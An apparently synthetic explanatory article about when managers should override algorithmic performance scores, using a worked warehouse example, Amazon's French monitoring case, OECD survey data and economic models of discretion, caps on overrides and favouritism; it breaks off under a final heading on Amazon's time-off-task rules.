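# Human override of algorithmic performance scores: when managers should depart from a metric, and how that discretion is audited

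## What a performance score records and what an override changes

Many employers use software that computes a performance score from records of work, such as barcode scans or call times. The score is a number or grade for how well one person worked over a day, a week or a month. Employers attach consequences to it, such as warnings, lost pay and dismissal, and the software raises a flag when a score crosses the threshold for one of them. An override is a human decision that replaces the score or stops the resulting consequence.

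Scoring of this kind is one part of algorithmic management, which Milanez, Lemmens and Ruggiu (2025), in *Algorithmic Management in the Workplace*, define as using software to fully or partly automate tasks traditionally done by human managers. *Fulfillment of the Work Games* (2025), a study of warehouse workers, describes warehouses and call centres as the workplaces where algorithmic monitoring is heaviest, and notes that managers rely on the scores when they sanction or dismiss people.

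### From a scan to a warning

Take an invented warehouse. A picker collects items from the shelves for customers' orders and scans each one, and every scan is a logged event. The software also logs her hours at the task. The company expects 100 units an hour, and her score is the number of units she picked as a share of the number expected in the hours logged. In one week she picks 3,280 units in 40 logged hours:

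$$\text{score} = \frac{\text{units picked}}{\text{logged hours} \times \text{expected rate}} = \frac{3{,}280}{40 \times 100} = 82\%$$

The threshold is 85%. The software flags her, and under the company's rules a flag leads to a written warning.

She needed 3,400 units to reach 85%, so she fell 120 short. With 3,396 she would have scored 84.9% and received the same flag. The threshold turns a quantity into a yes or a no, so a small counting error near it can decide whether a worker is flagged. Before the week began, people had also chosen which events to log, when the clock runs, where to set the threshold and what rate to expect. Amazon bases its productivity goals on factors such as customer demand and location, according to Human Resources Online's *Amazon uses AI to evaluate and sack warehouse workers*.

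CNIL's *Employee monitoring* (2024), an account by France's data protection authority of its own investigation, describes a real chain of this type in Amazon's French warehouses. Amazon stored a record of every scan, calculated indicators of quality, productivity and inactivity for each employee, and used them in weekly appraisals. The trigger appears in Wolters Kluwer's *Minimised work surveillance exists under the GDPR*, a legal commentary on the case. If a worker's performance fell by more than 10% from one week to the next, or she built up too much idle time, Amazon sent her an "awareness letter" to discuss whether she needed retraining. Disciplinary sanctions sometimes followed. (The CNIL fined the company €32 million in December 2023. Two years later, as PPC Land reported, France's highest administrative court cut the fine to €15 million. The court accepted three indicators that the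 regulator had ruled illegal, idle time among them, but agreed that Amazon had no good reason to keep all the data for 31 days.)

Amazon's idle-time indicator shows how a score can record an event without identifying its cause. A blue bar appeared on the supervisor's dashboard when a scanner sent no data for more than ten minutes during a task that the scanners tracked. The bar looked the same for all three typical causes that Amazon gave: a technical fault, an employee who had not mastered the task and needed help, and an excessive unauthorised break. The first calls for a repair, the second for training, and only the third for a warning.

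The scanners also recorded only part of what Amazon called indirect tasks, such as carrying bins to the picking areas or training new employees. A person who does a lot of useful work that a scoring system does not record can look slow.

None of this arithmetic needs artificial intelligence, since a spreadsheet can divide scans by hours. Call-centre software that scores the sentiment of a conversation does depend on AI. *AI Now Scores Every Call, and Workers Cannot See the Rules* (Pannini and Benassi, 2026) discusses software of this kind. The difference affects how a manager checks a result. He can compare a count of units with the scan log, but to check a sentiment score he has to listen to the call and form his own opinion of it.

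### Where a manager can step in

The picker's manager can intervene at the input data, at the score or at the consequence.

Suppose her scanner was out of order for two of the 40 hours. The manager corrects the logged time to 38 hours, and the software reruns the same formula. Her 3,280 units are now 86.3% of the expected 3,800, so the flag disappears. Removing about an hour and 25 minutes would have been enough to clear it.

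Suppose instead that the units and hours are right, but she spent the week in an aisle of bulky goods where nobody picks 100 an hour. With no false entry to correct, the manager has to replace the score itself, perhaps by recalculating it against 90 units an hour, which gives 91%. He then has to defend the figure of 90, which is harder than pointing to a broken scanner.

His remaining option is to leave the 82% alone and stop the warning.

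In each case the picker gets no warning that week, but the records differ, and they continue to have effects. If a manager corrects an input, the correction carries through to whatever the software later computes from it, such as a monthly average or a bonus. If the manager cancels the warning, the 82% stays on file and still lowers her average. Replacing the score can backfire under a rule like the one in Amazon's French warehouses, which compared each week with the week before. If a generous manager changes the 82 to 100 and she scores 88 the next week, the software calculates a 12% fall and triggers a letter, although she has improved.

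Whether a manager can override a score depends on the employer. A letter about Amazon's warehouses, quoted by Digital Trends, described a system that issued warnings and terminations "without input from supervisors". Amazon denied that it dismissed anyone automatically and, according to Human Resources Online, said supervisors could override the process.

### Corrective and excusing overrides

The broken scanner is a reason for a corrective override, which a manager makes because the score misstates the work done. In an excusing override, the score is right. Suppose the picker's scanner worked all week, she was at her station for the full 40 hours, and she picked 82 units an hour because her mother had died the weekend before. The 82% is accurate, but the manager stops the warning because it would be unfair to punish her for it.

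In both cases the manager acts on private information, meaning relevant facts that he knows but the software has no record of. The two cases still need different justifications.

When a manager makes a corrective override, he asserts a fact about the work that somebody else can check, for example by looking for the scanner fault in the maintenance log. If the fault was real, the new score is more accurate than the old one, and every picker with the same fault should get the same correction, whether or not the manager likes her. Scores that are too high should be corrected too. A picker who scored 104% because her scanner counted some items twice has a wrong score, even though no flag drew attention to it.

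A manager who overrides a score to excuse it is arguing that the employer should not attach the usual consequence to this result. He makes no new claim about the work, so evidence about picking cannot settle the question. He needs some rule about which circumstances count, how far they excuse a low score and for how long. The supporting facts concern the picker's life, and she may not want them in a personnel file. The rule also affects her colleagues, particularly anyone who scored 82% in the same week and got the warning.

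Confusing a measurement error with a reason for leniency causes harm either way. If the manager records a worker's bereavement as a scanner fault, perhaps out of tact, he falsifies the production data, and the warehouse may plan next week's shifts around a speed she did not reach. If he treats a real scanner fault as a reason for leniency, she keeps a score of 82% for a week in which she earned 86%, and she appears to owe him a favour.

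Before software scored performance, managers wanted discretion to deal with much the same problems that corrective and excusing overrides address, namely faulty measures and bad luck. *Determinants and Effects of Subjectivity in Incentives*, by Gibbs, Merchant and colleagues, examined bonuses using data from 526 department managers in 250 car dealerships. It found that firms used subjective bonuses to make up for perceived weaknesses in quantitative measures and to insure employees against downside risk in their pay. These bonuses are only loosely comparable to overrides, because a bonus is extra money rather than a reprieve from a warning, and protecting someone's pay from a bad month is quite different from making allowance for a death.

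### Two ways to be wrong

A flag is sound if the score accurately reflects the work and the consequence is fair. Otherwise, it is wrong. A manager can therefore err by overriding a sound flag or enforcing a wrong one.

Suppose the picker's 82% was accurate and she had no particular excuse. If the manager cancels the warning, pickers who met their targets learn that the standard isn't enforced for everyone, and she misses a warning that might have led to retraining. A common source of this error is leniency, the tendency of managers to rate people higher than their performance warrants. If the scanner had failed and the manager approves the warning anyway, she gets a mark on her disciplinary record because of faulty equipment. Managers make this mistake most easily when they rubber-stamp the software's output, meaning they approve it without examining it.

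Wrongly enforced flags are harder to find afterwards than wrongly overridden ones. A manager who sets a flag aside leaves an entry that somebody can question later. If he instead enforces a flag caused by a broken scanner, the file contains only a score of 82%, a threshold of 85% and a warning, which gives nobody a reason to check the scanner. A company that examines only its overrides will therefore catch some undeserved reprieves but no undeserved warnings. Its override rate, the share of flags that managers set aside, is little help by itself, because it would be low if the metric were excellent and also if managers never checked the flags.

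### How common the tools are

The best cross-country figures come from the survey behind an OECD paper by Milanez and colleagues. The OECD is an intergovernmental body of mostly rich countries. Between June and August 2024, the polling company Ipsos telephoned 6,047 mid-level managers at firms with 20 or more employees in France, Germany, Italy, Japan, Spain and the United States. The researchers stratified the sample by firm size and sector and weighted the answers to make them representative. The questions covered 15 uses of software: four for instructing workers, seven for monitoring them and four for evaluating them. The evaluation uses were setting targets, rewarding good performance, sanctioning poor performance and keeping a leaderboard.

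The figures below for overall adoption, and for evaluation in Europe and Japan, appear in the OECD's short brief on the results, *How widespread is algorithmic management in workplaces?* The remaining figures are from Stan (2026), *The AI Act may not reach most workplace surveillance*, which took them from the full paper.

| Share of firms that use | United States | Four European countries | Japan |
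|---|---|---|---|
| Any of the 15 tools | 90% | 79% | 40% |
| Any tool that evaluates workers | 90% | 35% | 11% |
| Software that sanctions poor performance | 67% | 4% | 1% |

Overall adoption hardly varies within Europe, from 76% in Italy to 78% in Germany and Spain and 81% in France. The bottom row, on sanctioning, matters most for overrides, and the figure for the United States is much higher than those for Europe. The brief gives only a six-country average for sanctioning, 14%, which is not close to the figure for any place in the table. An automatic link from a score to a warning, as in the invented warehouse, would be ordinary in America and unusual in Europe. Stan reports that the OECD attributes the gap to regulation. The brief is more cautious about why firms avoid the more consequential tools, and lists regulation along with social dialogue and the attitudes of firms and workers.

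The top row needs care because the OECD's definition of algorithmic management is broad, as the OECD acknowledges. A firm counts as an adopter if its software draws up the rota, even if nobody receives a score. Desmarais (2025), writing for Euronews, cited a smaller figure from a study for the European Commission with a narrower question. In that study, about a quarter of European workplaces used algorithms or AI to automate decisions that managers previously made. The OECD's fieldwork is also more than two years old.

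Many of the tools in these counts are not AI. The OECD says that they vary in sophistication and are "not necessarily AI-powered"; Stan makes the stronger claim that most are not. Legal rules written for AI may therefore not apply to a simple count of scans. These rules include the human-oversight duties that Pannini and Benassi expect the EU's AI Act to impose from December 2027.

The survey also asked managers at firms with such tools about their concerns, and nearly two-thirds had at least one. The most common, reported by 28%, was unclear accountability when a decision turns out to be wrong. Trouble following the software's logic and poor protection of workers' health each worried 27%. Still, 60% said that the tools had improved their decisions, and greater autonomy was one of the reasons. These are managers' opinions of their own judgement, and the survey did not include the workers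 they scored.

Nearly 90% of managers said their firms had at least one safeguard. The OECD's list of safeguards included risk assessments, software audits, guidelines, ethics officers or boards, complaint channels and consultation with workers. It did not list a manager's power to override a score separately, so the figures cannot show how many of the American firms that use software to sanction workers let anyone stop a sanction.

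## Whether managers should be allowed to override at all

An employer that attaches warnings to a performance score can forbid managers to change the result, let them override it whenever they see fit, or allow a limited number of overrides. Economists and psychologists have studied this choice for decades, mostly in other settings such as bonuses, hiring and medical diagnosis. The best choice depends on how much managers know that the score leaves out, and on how often they would override it for reasons other than correcting it.

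### What a manager's knowledge is worth

An employer wants effort but cannot see it, so she rewards results, which depend partly on luck. Economists call this problem moral hazard. In *Moral Hazard and Observability*, Holmstrom (1979) worked out when an additional, imperfect signal would improve a contract that rewards results. His answer became the informativeness principle, which holds that a contract should include every signal informative about the worker's effort. According to *The informativeness principle without the first-order approach*, economists consider it the most robust result in the study of moral hazard.

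Write $e$ for effort, $x$ for the score and $s$ for the extra signal. The signal is worthless only if the joint probability of score and signal splits in this way:

$$f(x, s \mid e) = g(x, s)\, h(x \mid e)$$

A signal can be left out of an assessment if someone who already knows the score would learn nothing more about effort from it. A scanner fault by itself reveals nothing about how hard a picker worked, but it belongs in the assessment because it changes what a score of 82% implies about her effort. An employer that ignores the fault log exposes the picker to bad luck and gets no extra effort in return.

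Holmstrom's result concerns information that can go into a contract. Much of what a manager knows cannot, because head office has no way to verify it, such as his impression that a picker spent half the week reassuring a nervous trainee. Baker, Gibbons and Murphy (1994), in *Subjective Performance Measures in Optimal Incentive Contracts*, studied agreements that combine an objective measure with a subjective assessment. The subjective part can offset the distortions that an imperfect measure causes, but the worker has to trust the firm to honour it, because the firm can save money by denying that she did well. The firm keeps its word only while the continuing relationship is worth more to it than the saving.

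A better objective measure can make it harder or easier for a firm to rely on subjective judgement. Baker and colleagues showed that the measure may let the firm do so well after breaking a promise to pay subjective bonuses that employees don't believe the promise. In other circumstances, it makes the employment relationship more valuable, so the firm is less tempted to break its promise and can rely more on subjective judgement. Improving a metric is therefore not in itself a reason to abolish overrides.

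The psychologist Paul Meehl supplied the standard example of a justified override in 1954. A formula may predict very well whether a man will go to the cinema this week, but anyone who knows that he has just broken his leg should ignore it. Iakovlev and Liang (2024), in *The Value of Context*, quote a version of this example and then ask how much such knowledge is worth on average. In their model an algorithm considers the same long list of facts about everybody. A human considers fewer facts, but can choose the ones that matter for the person in front of her. They define the value of context as

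$$v = \max_{H} U(H) - U(\varnothing)$$

where $U(H)$ is the person's payoff when the evaluator learns the set of facts $H$ on top of the standard ones, and the maximum runs over every set small enough for a human to take in. This is a generous measure, since it assumes that the conversation always turns up the most helpful facts.

Letting a human choose which facts to consider can be very valuable in a single case, because one fact may reverse the meaning of another. But Iakovlev and Liang proved that the expected value of this choice shrinks towards zero as the number of possible facts grows, provided nobody knows beforehand which facts matter or in which direction. More facts give the human more selections to choose from, but they also leave more unknown after any selection, so each selection moves her estimate less. This second effect eventually outweighs the first, and the algorithm then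 beats even the best-case human for a person who benefits from accuracy. If the human sees 10% of the facts and the algorithm sees 90%, this happens once there are at least 14 facts, under mild conditions on the payoffs.

That is an argument against overriding some scores, but the proof fails if only a few facts matter and the person can mention all of them, or if the effect of a fact is known in advance. A broken leg has a known effect. So does a broken scanner, which records nothing for a period the manager can look up. The warehouse score in the invented example is also very different from the algorithm in the model, because it has only two inputs, units and hours. Call-centre software that computes sentiment from many features of a conversation is a closer match. A manager who wants to override that score because of a vague mixture of circumstances, such as a new team, a bad month and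 some difficult customers, probably has little to add.

In the model, people must also choose between the human and the algorithm, whereas a manager who can override sees both the score and the context. In principle, that manager should do better than either alone. Iakovlev and Liang describe the evidence on such combinations as mixed, since algorithmic advice sometimes makes people's decisions less accurate.

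Their model implies that a risk-averse worker whose pay depends on the evaluation should prefer a human evaluator, because an evaluator with less information gives verdicts closer to the average. Pickers who are consulted on the question may therefore have good reasons to want a manager in charge, even if the manager is the less accurate judge.

### Favourites and lobbying

The case against discretion starts with the manager's feelings about the people he manages. Canice Prendergast and Robert Topel modelled favouritism in 1996, and Kusterer and Sliwka (2022), in *Social Preferences and Rating Biases in Subjective Performance Evaluations*, set out a version of their model. A supervisor cares about accuracy but also about the worker, who gains from a higher rating. The rating that suits him best is

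$$\text{rating} = \text{best estimate} + \frac{\text{regard for the worker} \times \text{value of a point to her}}{\text{weight on accuracy}}$$

Suppose two pickers both deserve 82%, and the manager adds one point for a picker he hardly knows and four for a friend. With a threshold of 85%, only the friend avoids the warning. The formula also predicts that the inflation grows with the stakes, as Kusterer and Sliwka found in an online experiment where ratings determined bonuses. An employer that raises the penalty from a warning to dismissal should therefore expect more bias in overrides, even from the same managers.

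The employer can raise the weight on accuracy, which in the original model means penalising the supervisor for departing from an assessment based on the firm's own information. But if the firm's only information is the score, the penalty falls on every override, including justified ones, and a cautious manager will enforce even a score produced by a broken scanner. To avoid this, the employer needs some independent evidence, such as a maintenance log.

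Favouritism does more damage than a few undeserved reprieves because, as Delfgaauw and Souverijn (2014) note in *Biased Supervision*, it weakens the link between effort and pay, and so the reason to make an effort. Their model is about a supervisor who favours certain tasks rather than certain employees. They imagine a shop manager who cares about her shop's reputation for service, while headquarters can observe only sales. The salesman neglects service if his bonus depends only on sales, and neglects sales if it depends only on her opinion. If the bonus requires both a sales target and a good evaluation, each requirement limits the neglect that the other would cause alone.

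Letting managers override a score works best when the score and the manager give too much weight to different tasks. If both give too much weight to the same task, and the manager does so more than the score, no bonus the manager awards can restore the balance. Suppose a warehouse score measures picking speed and ignores work on the loading dock. A manager who cares mainly about clearing the dock before the lorries leave might use overrides to reward pickers who help there, which corrects the score up to the point where picking suffers. A manager who gives picking speed even more weight than the score does would not make that correction.

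Discretion can also waste employees' time and effort, even when the manager decides every case properly. In 1988 the economist Paul Milgrom used the term "influence activities" for the time and effort employees spend trying to persuade the decision-maker. Pickers who know a manager can cancel warnings have a reason to prepare excuses, try to win him over and complain about one another's reprieves. Milgrom concluded that firms sometimes do well to limit discretion, especially over decisions that matter a great deal to employees and little to the firm. Minor warnings may fit that description, but dismissals do not, because the firm also loses when it dismisses a good worker by mistake.

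### Formulas against judgement

Even an impartial manager may be worse than a formula at weighing evidence. *Mechanical Versus Clinical Data Combination in Selection and Admissions Decisions*, a 2013 meta-analysis by Kuncel, Klieger and colleagues, pooled 25 samples from 17 studies. Each study compared predictions made by applying a formula to information about applicants with predictions based on the overall judgement of experts who knew the job and the organisation. The figures are correlations between the prediction and the later outcome, so 1 means a perfect prediction and 0 a useless one.

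| Outcome predicted | Formula | Expert judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Job performance | 0.44 | 0.28 |
| Advancement | 0.42 | 0.36 |
| Performance in training | 0.31 | 0.16 |
| Student grades | 0.58 | 0.48 |
| Other academic results | 0.47 | 0.46 |

For job performance, the formulas' predictions had a correlation with the outcome more than 50% higher than the experts' predictions did. Squaring the correlations shows that the formulas accounted for about 19% of the differences between people, compared with about 8% for the experts. The experts had at least the same information, and often more. With the strictest correction for formulas that fit their original sample too closely, the formulas' advantage disappeared for two of the outcomes but did not reverse.

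Kuncel and colleagues attribute much of formulas' advantage over experts to the experts' inconsistency. An expert gives past achievements a lot of weight for one candidate and little for the next, and these variations are mostly noise. Earlier research that they cite found that a formula built from an expert's own average weights predicts better than the expert does. *Clinical versus mechanical prediction*, an older meta-analysis on health and behaviour by Grove, Zald and colleagues, is less favourable to formulas. It found them about 10% more accurate on average, but substantially better in only 33% to 47% of the studies, depending on the analysis.

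These results may carry over only partly to overrides. The studies in the hiring meta-analysis predicted how applicants would do, whereas a performance score describes work already done. The studies typically measured job performance by a supervisor's rating, so the formulas did better at predicting human judgements. Nobody derived the warehouse score from evidence about good picking, and an employer cannot defend an untested formula by citing the success of tested ones.

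Kuncel and colleagues observe that people are good at collecting information and poor at combining it, and that division of labour does carry over to overrides. A manager who reports a broken scanner and lets the software recalculate the score is supplying information, which people do well. If he decides instead that the week "felt more like a 90", he is combining the information himself, which formulas usually do better.

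### The break-even point

Whether overrides help on balance depends partly on how many errors the employer makes with and without them. If 20 of 100 flags are wrong and nobody may override them, the employer's only errors are 20 undeserved warnings.

Suppose a manager can override the flags. He catches 14 of the 20 wrong flags and enforces the other six, but he also sets aside $n$ of the 80 sound flags. The employer then makes $6 + n$ errors, which is fewer than the 20 it would make without overrides only if $n$ is below 14, or 17.5% of the sound flags. At exactly 14, the two policies produce the same number of errors but harm different people.

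The general version needs five quantities. Let $w$ be the share of flags that are wrong, $c$ the share of those that the manager catches, and $m$ the share of sound flags that he mistakenly sets aside. Let $C_E$ be the cost of enforcing a wrong flag and $C_O$ the cost of overriding a sound one. Overrides reduce the total cost if

$$w\,c\,C_E > (1-w)\,m\,C_O, \quad\text{that is, if}\quad m < \frac{w}{1-w}\cdot c\cdot\frac{C_E}{C_O}$$

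With the numbers above, the limit is 0.25 × 0.7 × 1, or 17.5%. If an undeserved warning is three times as harmful as an undeserved reprieve, the limit rises to 52.5%, or 42 of the 80 sound flags. If the reprieve is instead twice as harmful as the warning, the limit falls to 8.75%, or seven flags. Reviewing flags also takes time, so the reduction in harm must be large enough to justify that time.

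The quality of the metric matters just as much. Suppose again that upholding a wrong flag and setting aside a sound one do equal harm, and that the manager catches 70% of the wrong flags. If only 5% of flags are wrong, he must set aside fewer than 4% of the sound ones to do more good than harm, which few people could do. If 40% are wrong, he can set aside nearly half of the sound ones and still do more good than harm.

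Overrides help if the share that are justified exceeds $C_O / (C_O + C_E)$, where $C_O$ is the harm from overriding a correct flag and $C_E$ is the harm from letting a wrong flag stand. If the two harms are equal, more than half of the overrides must be justified. The employer can estimate the justified share from a sample of overrides, without finding out how many wrong flags the managers missed. Choosing values for $C_O$ and $C_E$ is harder. The worker bears most of the harm from an undeserved warning, so an employer that counts only its own losses will set $C_E$ too low and permit too few overrides.

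This arithmetic holds the 20 and the 80 fixed, but they may change. If pickers learn that the manager cancels most warnings, some may slow down, which would increase the number of sound flags.

### Why a cap can restrain a biased manager

Employers can limit overrides rather than forbid them or allow them without restriction. *Selecting Applicants* (Frankel, 2019) analyses this choice for hiring. A firm wants to fill a fixed number of places with the best applicants. It sees their test results, while the manager also interviews them and forms a private impression that nobody can verify. But the manager likes some applicants for reasons unrelated to their quality. If the firm hires strictly by test result, it loses good applicants who test badly. Full discretion would let the manager hire those applicants, but also his favourites.

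How much should the firm believe him? Compare applicants with the same test result. In Frankel's main example, where all the quantities follow normal distributions, each extra point of enthusiasm from the manager is worth this fraction of a point of quality to the firm:

$$\frac{\eta}{\eta + \sigma_B^2}$$

Here $\eta$ measures how much the manager's opinions vary because of what he has learned about quality, and $\sigma_B^2$ measures how much they vary because of bias. The firm should discount his enthusiasm by half if the two are equal, and by three quarters if $\sigma_B^2$ is three times $\eta$.

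The best contract in this example lets the manager hire anyone he likes as long as the average test result of those he hires stays above a floor. He has to offset any hire with a very low result by hiring others who scored well, so he must save such exceptions for the people he rates most highly. The more biased or less informed he is, the higher the firm should set the floor. A rougher version divides the test results into bands and fixes a hiring rate for each. For example, the manager might hire nobody from the lowest band and 10%, 25% and 50% of applicants from the next three. In Frankel's calculations for groups of 12 to 96 applicants, both versions captured most of the possible benefit, and the floor did better than the bands.

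An employer could adapt the bands to flags by letting a manager set aside, say, 30% of those just below the threshold and 10% of those far below it. Frankel did not study this use, and he assumes that nobody can check the manager's information, so caps make most sense for overrides that rest on the manager's word. Where a maintenance log confirms the fault, the employer can check the evidence itself and doesn't need to limit corrections. A broken scanner can produce a score of 40% as easily as one of 82%, so allowing fewer exceptions for very low scores would prevent managers from correcting some of the clearest mistakes.

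They also depend on which flags he sets aside first when his overrides are limited. Suppose a soft-hearted manager would like to set aside 40 of the 100 flags: the 14 wrong ones he recognises and 26 sound ones. The employer caps him at 15.

| Policy | Wrong flags enforced | Sound flags set aside | Total errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| No overrides | 20 | 0 | 20 |
| No cap | 6 | 26 | 32 |
| Cap of 15, most deserving first | 6 | 1 | 7 |
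| Cap of 15, random order (average) | 14.75 | 9.75 | 24.5 |
| Cap of 15, undeserving favourites first | 20 | 15 | 35 |

The cap works well if the manager puts the most deserving cases first. If he chooses at random among the 40, the cap limits the errors but still leaves more than a ban would. If he puts undeserving friends first, the cap is worse than no cap because it blocks the justified overrides. Frankel's analysis similarly requires that the people the manager prefers be, on average, the better ones. In the extreme case where he prefers the worse ones, the firm would do better to choose at random.

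### What a cap costs when many exceptions are deserved

Suppose that a software update disrupts the scanners for a week and 60 of the 100 flags are wrong. With a cap of 15 exceptions, even an honest and well-informed manager has to enforce at least 45 undeserved warnings. A milder version of the problem arises when the employer cannot tell its good managers from its biased ones. In Frankel's model, the floor then constrains both the best-informed and the most biased managers, since both want to make many exceptions.

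A fixed allowance also makes the manager consider whether an override would be more useful later. *Budgeting Discretion* (Pokharel, Das and Fowler, 2026) models a caseworker who has $K$ overrides to use over $T$ periods. Her best policy is to override only when the gain is at least as large as the value of keeping the override for later. The model assumes that she is unbiased, and the limit represents scarce resources such as housing places, so the paper does not support the idea that caps restrain favouritism.

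With one override and two periods, the value of waiting is the expected gain in the last period. Suppose that half the time an override would achieve nothing, and otherwise it would bring an average gain of 10. The expected gain is 5, so in the first period the manager should refuse any case worth less than 5, even though an override would help. With more periods and more overrides, the threshold depends on how many of each remain. Pokharel and colleagues proved that the overall scale of the gains does not affect how often she should override, because doubling every gain also doubles the value of waiting. The distribution of gains does affect it. If a few cases are far more serious than the rest, she should save overrides for them, but if the cases are much alike, she should use overrides early and routinely.

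A cap on overrides makes sense for housing, where giving a place to one family means another family can't have it. Cancelling a warehouse picker's warning takes nothing from her colleagues, so a cap there creates an artificial scarcity. Two pickers with identical claims may get different answers because one of them asked in the last week of the quarter, after the cap had been reached.

Records from homelessness services in St. Louis suggest that such pressures affect real decisions. Pokharel and colleagues used data from 2008 to 2014, when caseworkers placed households in emergency shelter or in scarcer transitional housing. No algorithm was in use, so the researchers inferred the usual rule from past placements and counted placements that broke it as overrides. When the rule pointed to transitional housing, caseworkers were less likely to choose a shelter instead if more people had left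 transitional housing in the previous week. A one standard deviation increase in these exits was associated with 19% lower odds of such an override. The odds of any override were 24% higher on Mondays than from Tuesday to Friday, though staffing and the mix of cases after a weekend could explain that.

### When each policy does best

A ban on overrides works best when the score rarely flags workers wrongly and the manager knows little that the records lack, or when the manager's likes and dislikes would outweigh any such knowledge. Scores built from many tested inputs come closer to the first case than simple counts do. The employer still needs someone to correct false inputs and rerun the score, but a clerk who has never met the worker can do this with a fault log and a calculator.

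A cap on overrides suits a workplace where the manager has some bias but also useful knowledge that nobody can verify. The number of deserved exceptions must be small and fairly steady, and the manager must be inclined to help the most deserving people first. The employer should not count corrections of documented errors toward the cap, and should lift it when a fault affects many people at once. Otherwise, the employer will sometimes enforce warnings it knows are wrong.

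Letting managers override freely works best when many flags are wrong, an undeserved warning does serious harm, and the manager can tell good reasons from bad ones. Discretion is safer when managers must give reasons that others can check, because favouritism is then harder to hide. If 40% of flags are wrong, even a fairly lenient manager will prevent more errors than he causes, but the employer then has a stronger reason to fix the metric.

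## Work the score misses

The picker in the invented warehouse scored 82% because the software compared her 3,280 units with what it expected from 40 hours of picking. Suppose that she spent three of those hours training a recruit, at her manager's request. The manager removes them, and the software recalculates:

$$\frac{3{,}280}{37 \times 100} = 88.6\%$$

That clears the 85% threshold, so the flag disappears. Removing even half of the session would be enough, so the manager can work without its exact length. But he has to find out whether she picked anything during it. If she picked 90 of the units while the recruit watched, he has to subtract those along with the hours, which leaves 3,190 units in 37 hours, or 86.2%.

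Four questions help a manager decide whether a fact justifies a corrective override:

1. Is the fact about the work?
2. Is it missing from the score?
3. Can somebody else check it?
4. Would anyone in the same position get the same correction?

The training session passes if the rota or the recruit confirms it and other trainers get the same treatment. An illness or a death in the family fails the first question, so it can support only an excusing override. The second question prevents double counting. If the company already sets a lower target for pickers who train recruits, also removing the hours would credit her twice for the same work. A claim that fails only the third question may still be true, but it depends on the manager's word, so an employer has reason to cap such overrides. For the fourth, the manager should be able to state a general rule, such as "training at a manager's request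 doesn't count as picking time", and apply it to a picker he dislikes.

### Faulty data

Scanners break, clocks keep running after a shift ends, and two people sometimes work under one login. Managers can check for these errors in device logs and repair tickets. They can also check the scans of people working nearby, because a network failure stops every scanner in the area, while a flat battery stops only one. A picker's report of a fault is better evidence if she made it when the fault happened than if she made it days later, after seeing her score.

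Most equipment has some fault in its history, so a manager who wants to help somebody can usually find one. He should have to match the fault to the missing minutes. A scanner that was down from 10:00 to 10:20 explains 20 minutes without scans, but not a slow week. He can also search the logs only for people he likes. If the network failed, the employer should correct the hours of everyone it affected, including those who never complained and those whose scores were high enough anyway.

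### Unrecorded work

Amazon's French scanners only partly captured work such as training colleagues, moving bins and checking for process errors, according to Wolters Kluwer. There is usually evidence of such work outside the scoring system. A new recruit, for example, has a start date and a training record, and somebody assigned the trainer. The recruit's hours also limit what people can claim, since three pickers cannot each have been his only trainer for the same three hours. Informal help is harder to verify. "She's always helping people" may be true, but it doesn't specify how many hours she spent, and a manager can say it about any friend.

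A manager can also use this discretion against a picker, by asking her to train someone and then enforcing the warning she gets when her score drops. The request may have been only spoken, leaving no record. A short message or rota entry made before the training starts protects her if the manager forgets the request or lies about it.

Some people do more of this work than others. In *Gender Differences in Accepting and Receiving Requests for Tasks with Low Promotability*, Babcock, Recalde and colleagues (2017) studied tasks that everyone wants done but would rather leave to somebody else. In their laboratory experiment, groups of three had two minutes to find a volunteer to click a button. The volunteer earned $1.25 and the other two earned $2 each, but if nobody clicked, all three got $1. In mixed groups, women volunteered about 50% more often than men. In single-sex groups, men and women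 volunteered equally often, which suggests the gap came from what people expected of one another rather than from women being generally more willing to help.

In the next version of the experiment, an added participant could ask one member of the group to volunteer. Women received 44% more requests than men, and they agreed to 76% of them, compared with 51% for men. Clicking a button for a small payment is very different from training a warehouse recruit, and the experiment did not involve performance scores. But if requests at work follow the same pattern, a score that ignores training will understate women's work more than men's. Overrides will not fully correct this if managers grant them only to people who ask. The employer would do better to give training its own time code, so that those hours are left out of the picking score.

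### A harder mix of tasks

Two pickers can work equally well and get different scores because one of them had bulkier goods to pick. *The "Injury-Productivity Trade-off"* (2024), a report on Amazon by the majority staff of the US Senate Health, Education, Labor, and Pensions (HELP) Committee, quotes a former packer who had 37 seconds to pack each box, whether it held one item or 30.

The remedy is to set an expected rate for each type of work and add up the results:

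$$\text{score} = \frac{\text{units picked}}{h_1 r_1 + h_2 r_2 + \cdots}$$

Here $h$ is the hours spent on one type of work and $r$ is the expected rate for it. Suppose a colleague also picked 3,280 units in 40 hours, but spent 16 of those hours in a bulky-item aisle where the expected rate is 70 an hour. The software should have set his target at 3,520 units, with 2,400 from the ordinary aisles and 1,120 from the bulky one, which gives him a score of 93.2%.

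The result depends on the figure of 70, which the manager can get from the speeds of other people who worked in that aisle, preferably people whose speed in ordinary aisles he also knows. Otherwise, if the warehouse tends to send its slowest pickers there, the aisle will look harder than it is. Weights and dimensions in the stock records can help support the figure.

Managers can easily abuse this ground for an override because nearly every job is harder than some other job. A manager who wants to raise a score from 82% to 85% can work backwards and claim that the right rate for the week was 96 units an hour instead of 100, and nobody could easily prove him wrong. An employer can prevent this by setting the rates before the week begins. The same rates should lower the scores of people who spent the week in the easy aisles.

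Amazon handles part of the problem by comparing workers with one another. Its lawyers told the Senate committee that the company judges each worker's speed against that of others doing the same job at the same site in the same week, and that the slowest 5% may face discipline. The comparison adjusts for conditions that slow everybody, such as a heatwave, but not for one worker having a harder aisle than her colleagues. There will also be a slowest 5% even in a week when everyone works well.

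### Events outside the worker's control

When a conveyor stops, a picker's score is wrong as a measure of her work, even if the log is accurate. She may have been at her station with a working scanner and picked nothing for 40 minutes because no items arrived, but the score counts those minutes as time when she could have been picking. Shortages of stock or orders have the same effect, as do fire alarms.

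Stoppages rarely affect only one person, so a manager can check a claim by looking for a simultaneous drop in other people's scans. Workers who exaggerate usually blame a short stoppage for a long gap in their scans. If the belt restarted at 11:00 and everyone else was scanning by 11:05, the stoppage does not explain why one picker didn't start again until 11:40.

A manager may also have reasons to deny that the event happened. According to the Senate HELP Committee, Amazon managers must explain to site and regional leaders why a warehouse missed its daily goals. Such a manager may prefer to blame a slow picker rather than a conveyor that he failed to get repaired. The repair log should therefore come from somebody other than the manager whose results depend on it.

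### Amazon's rules for time off task

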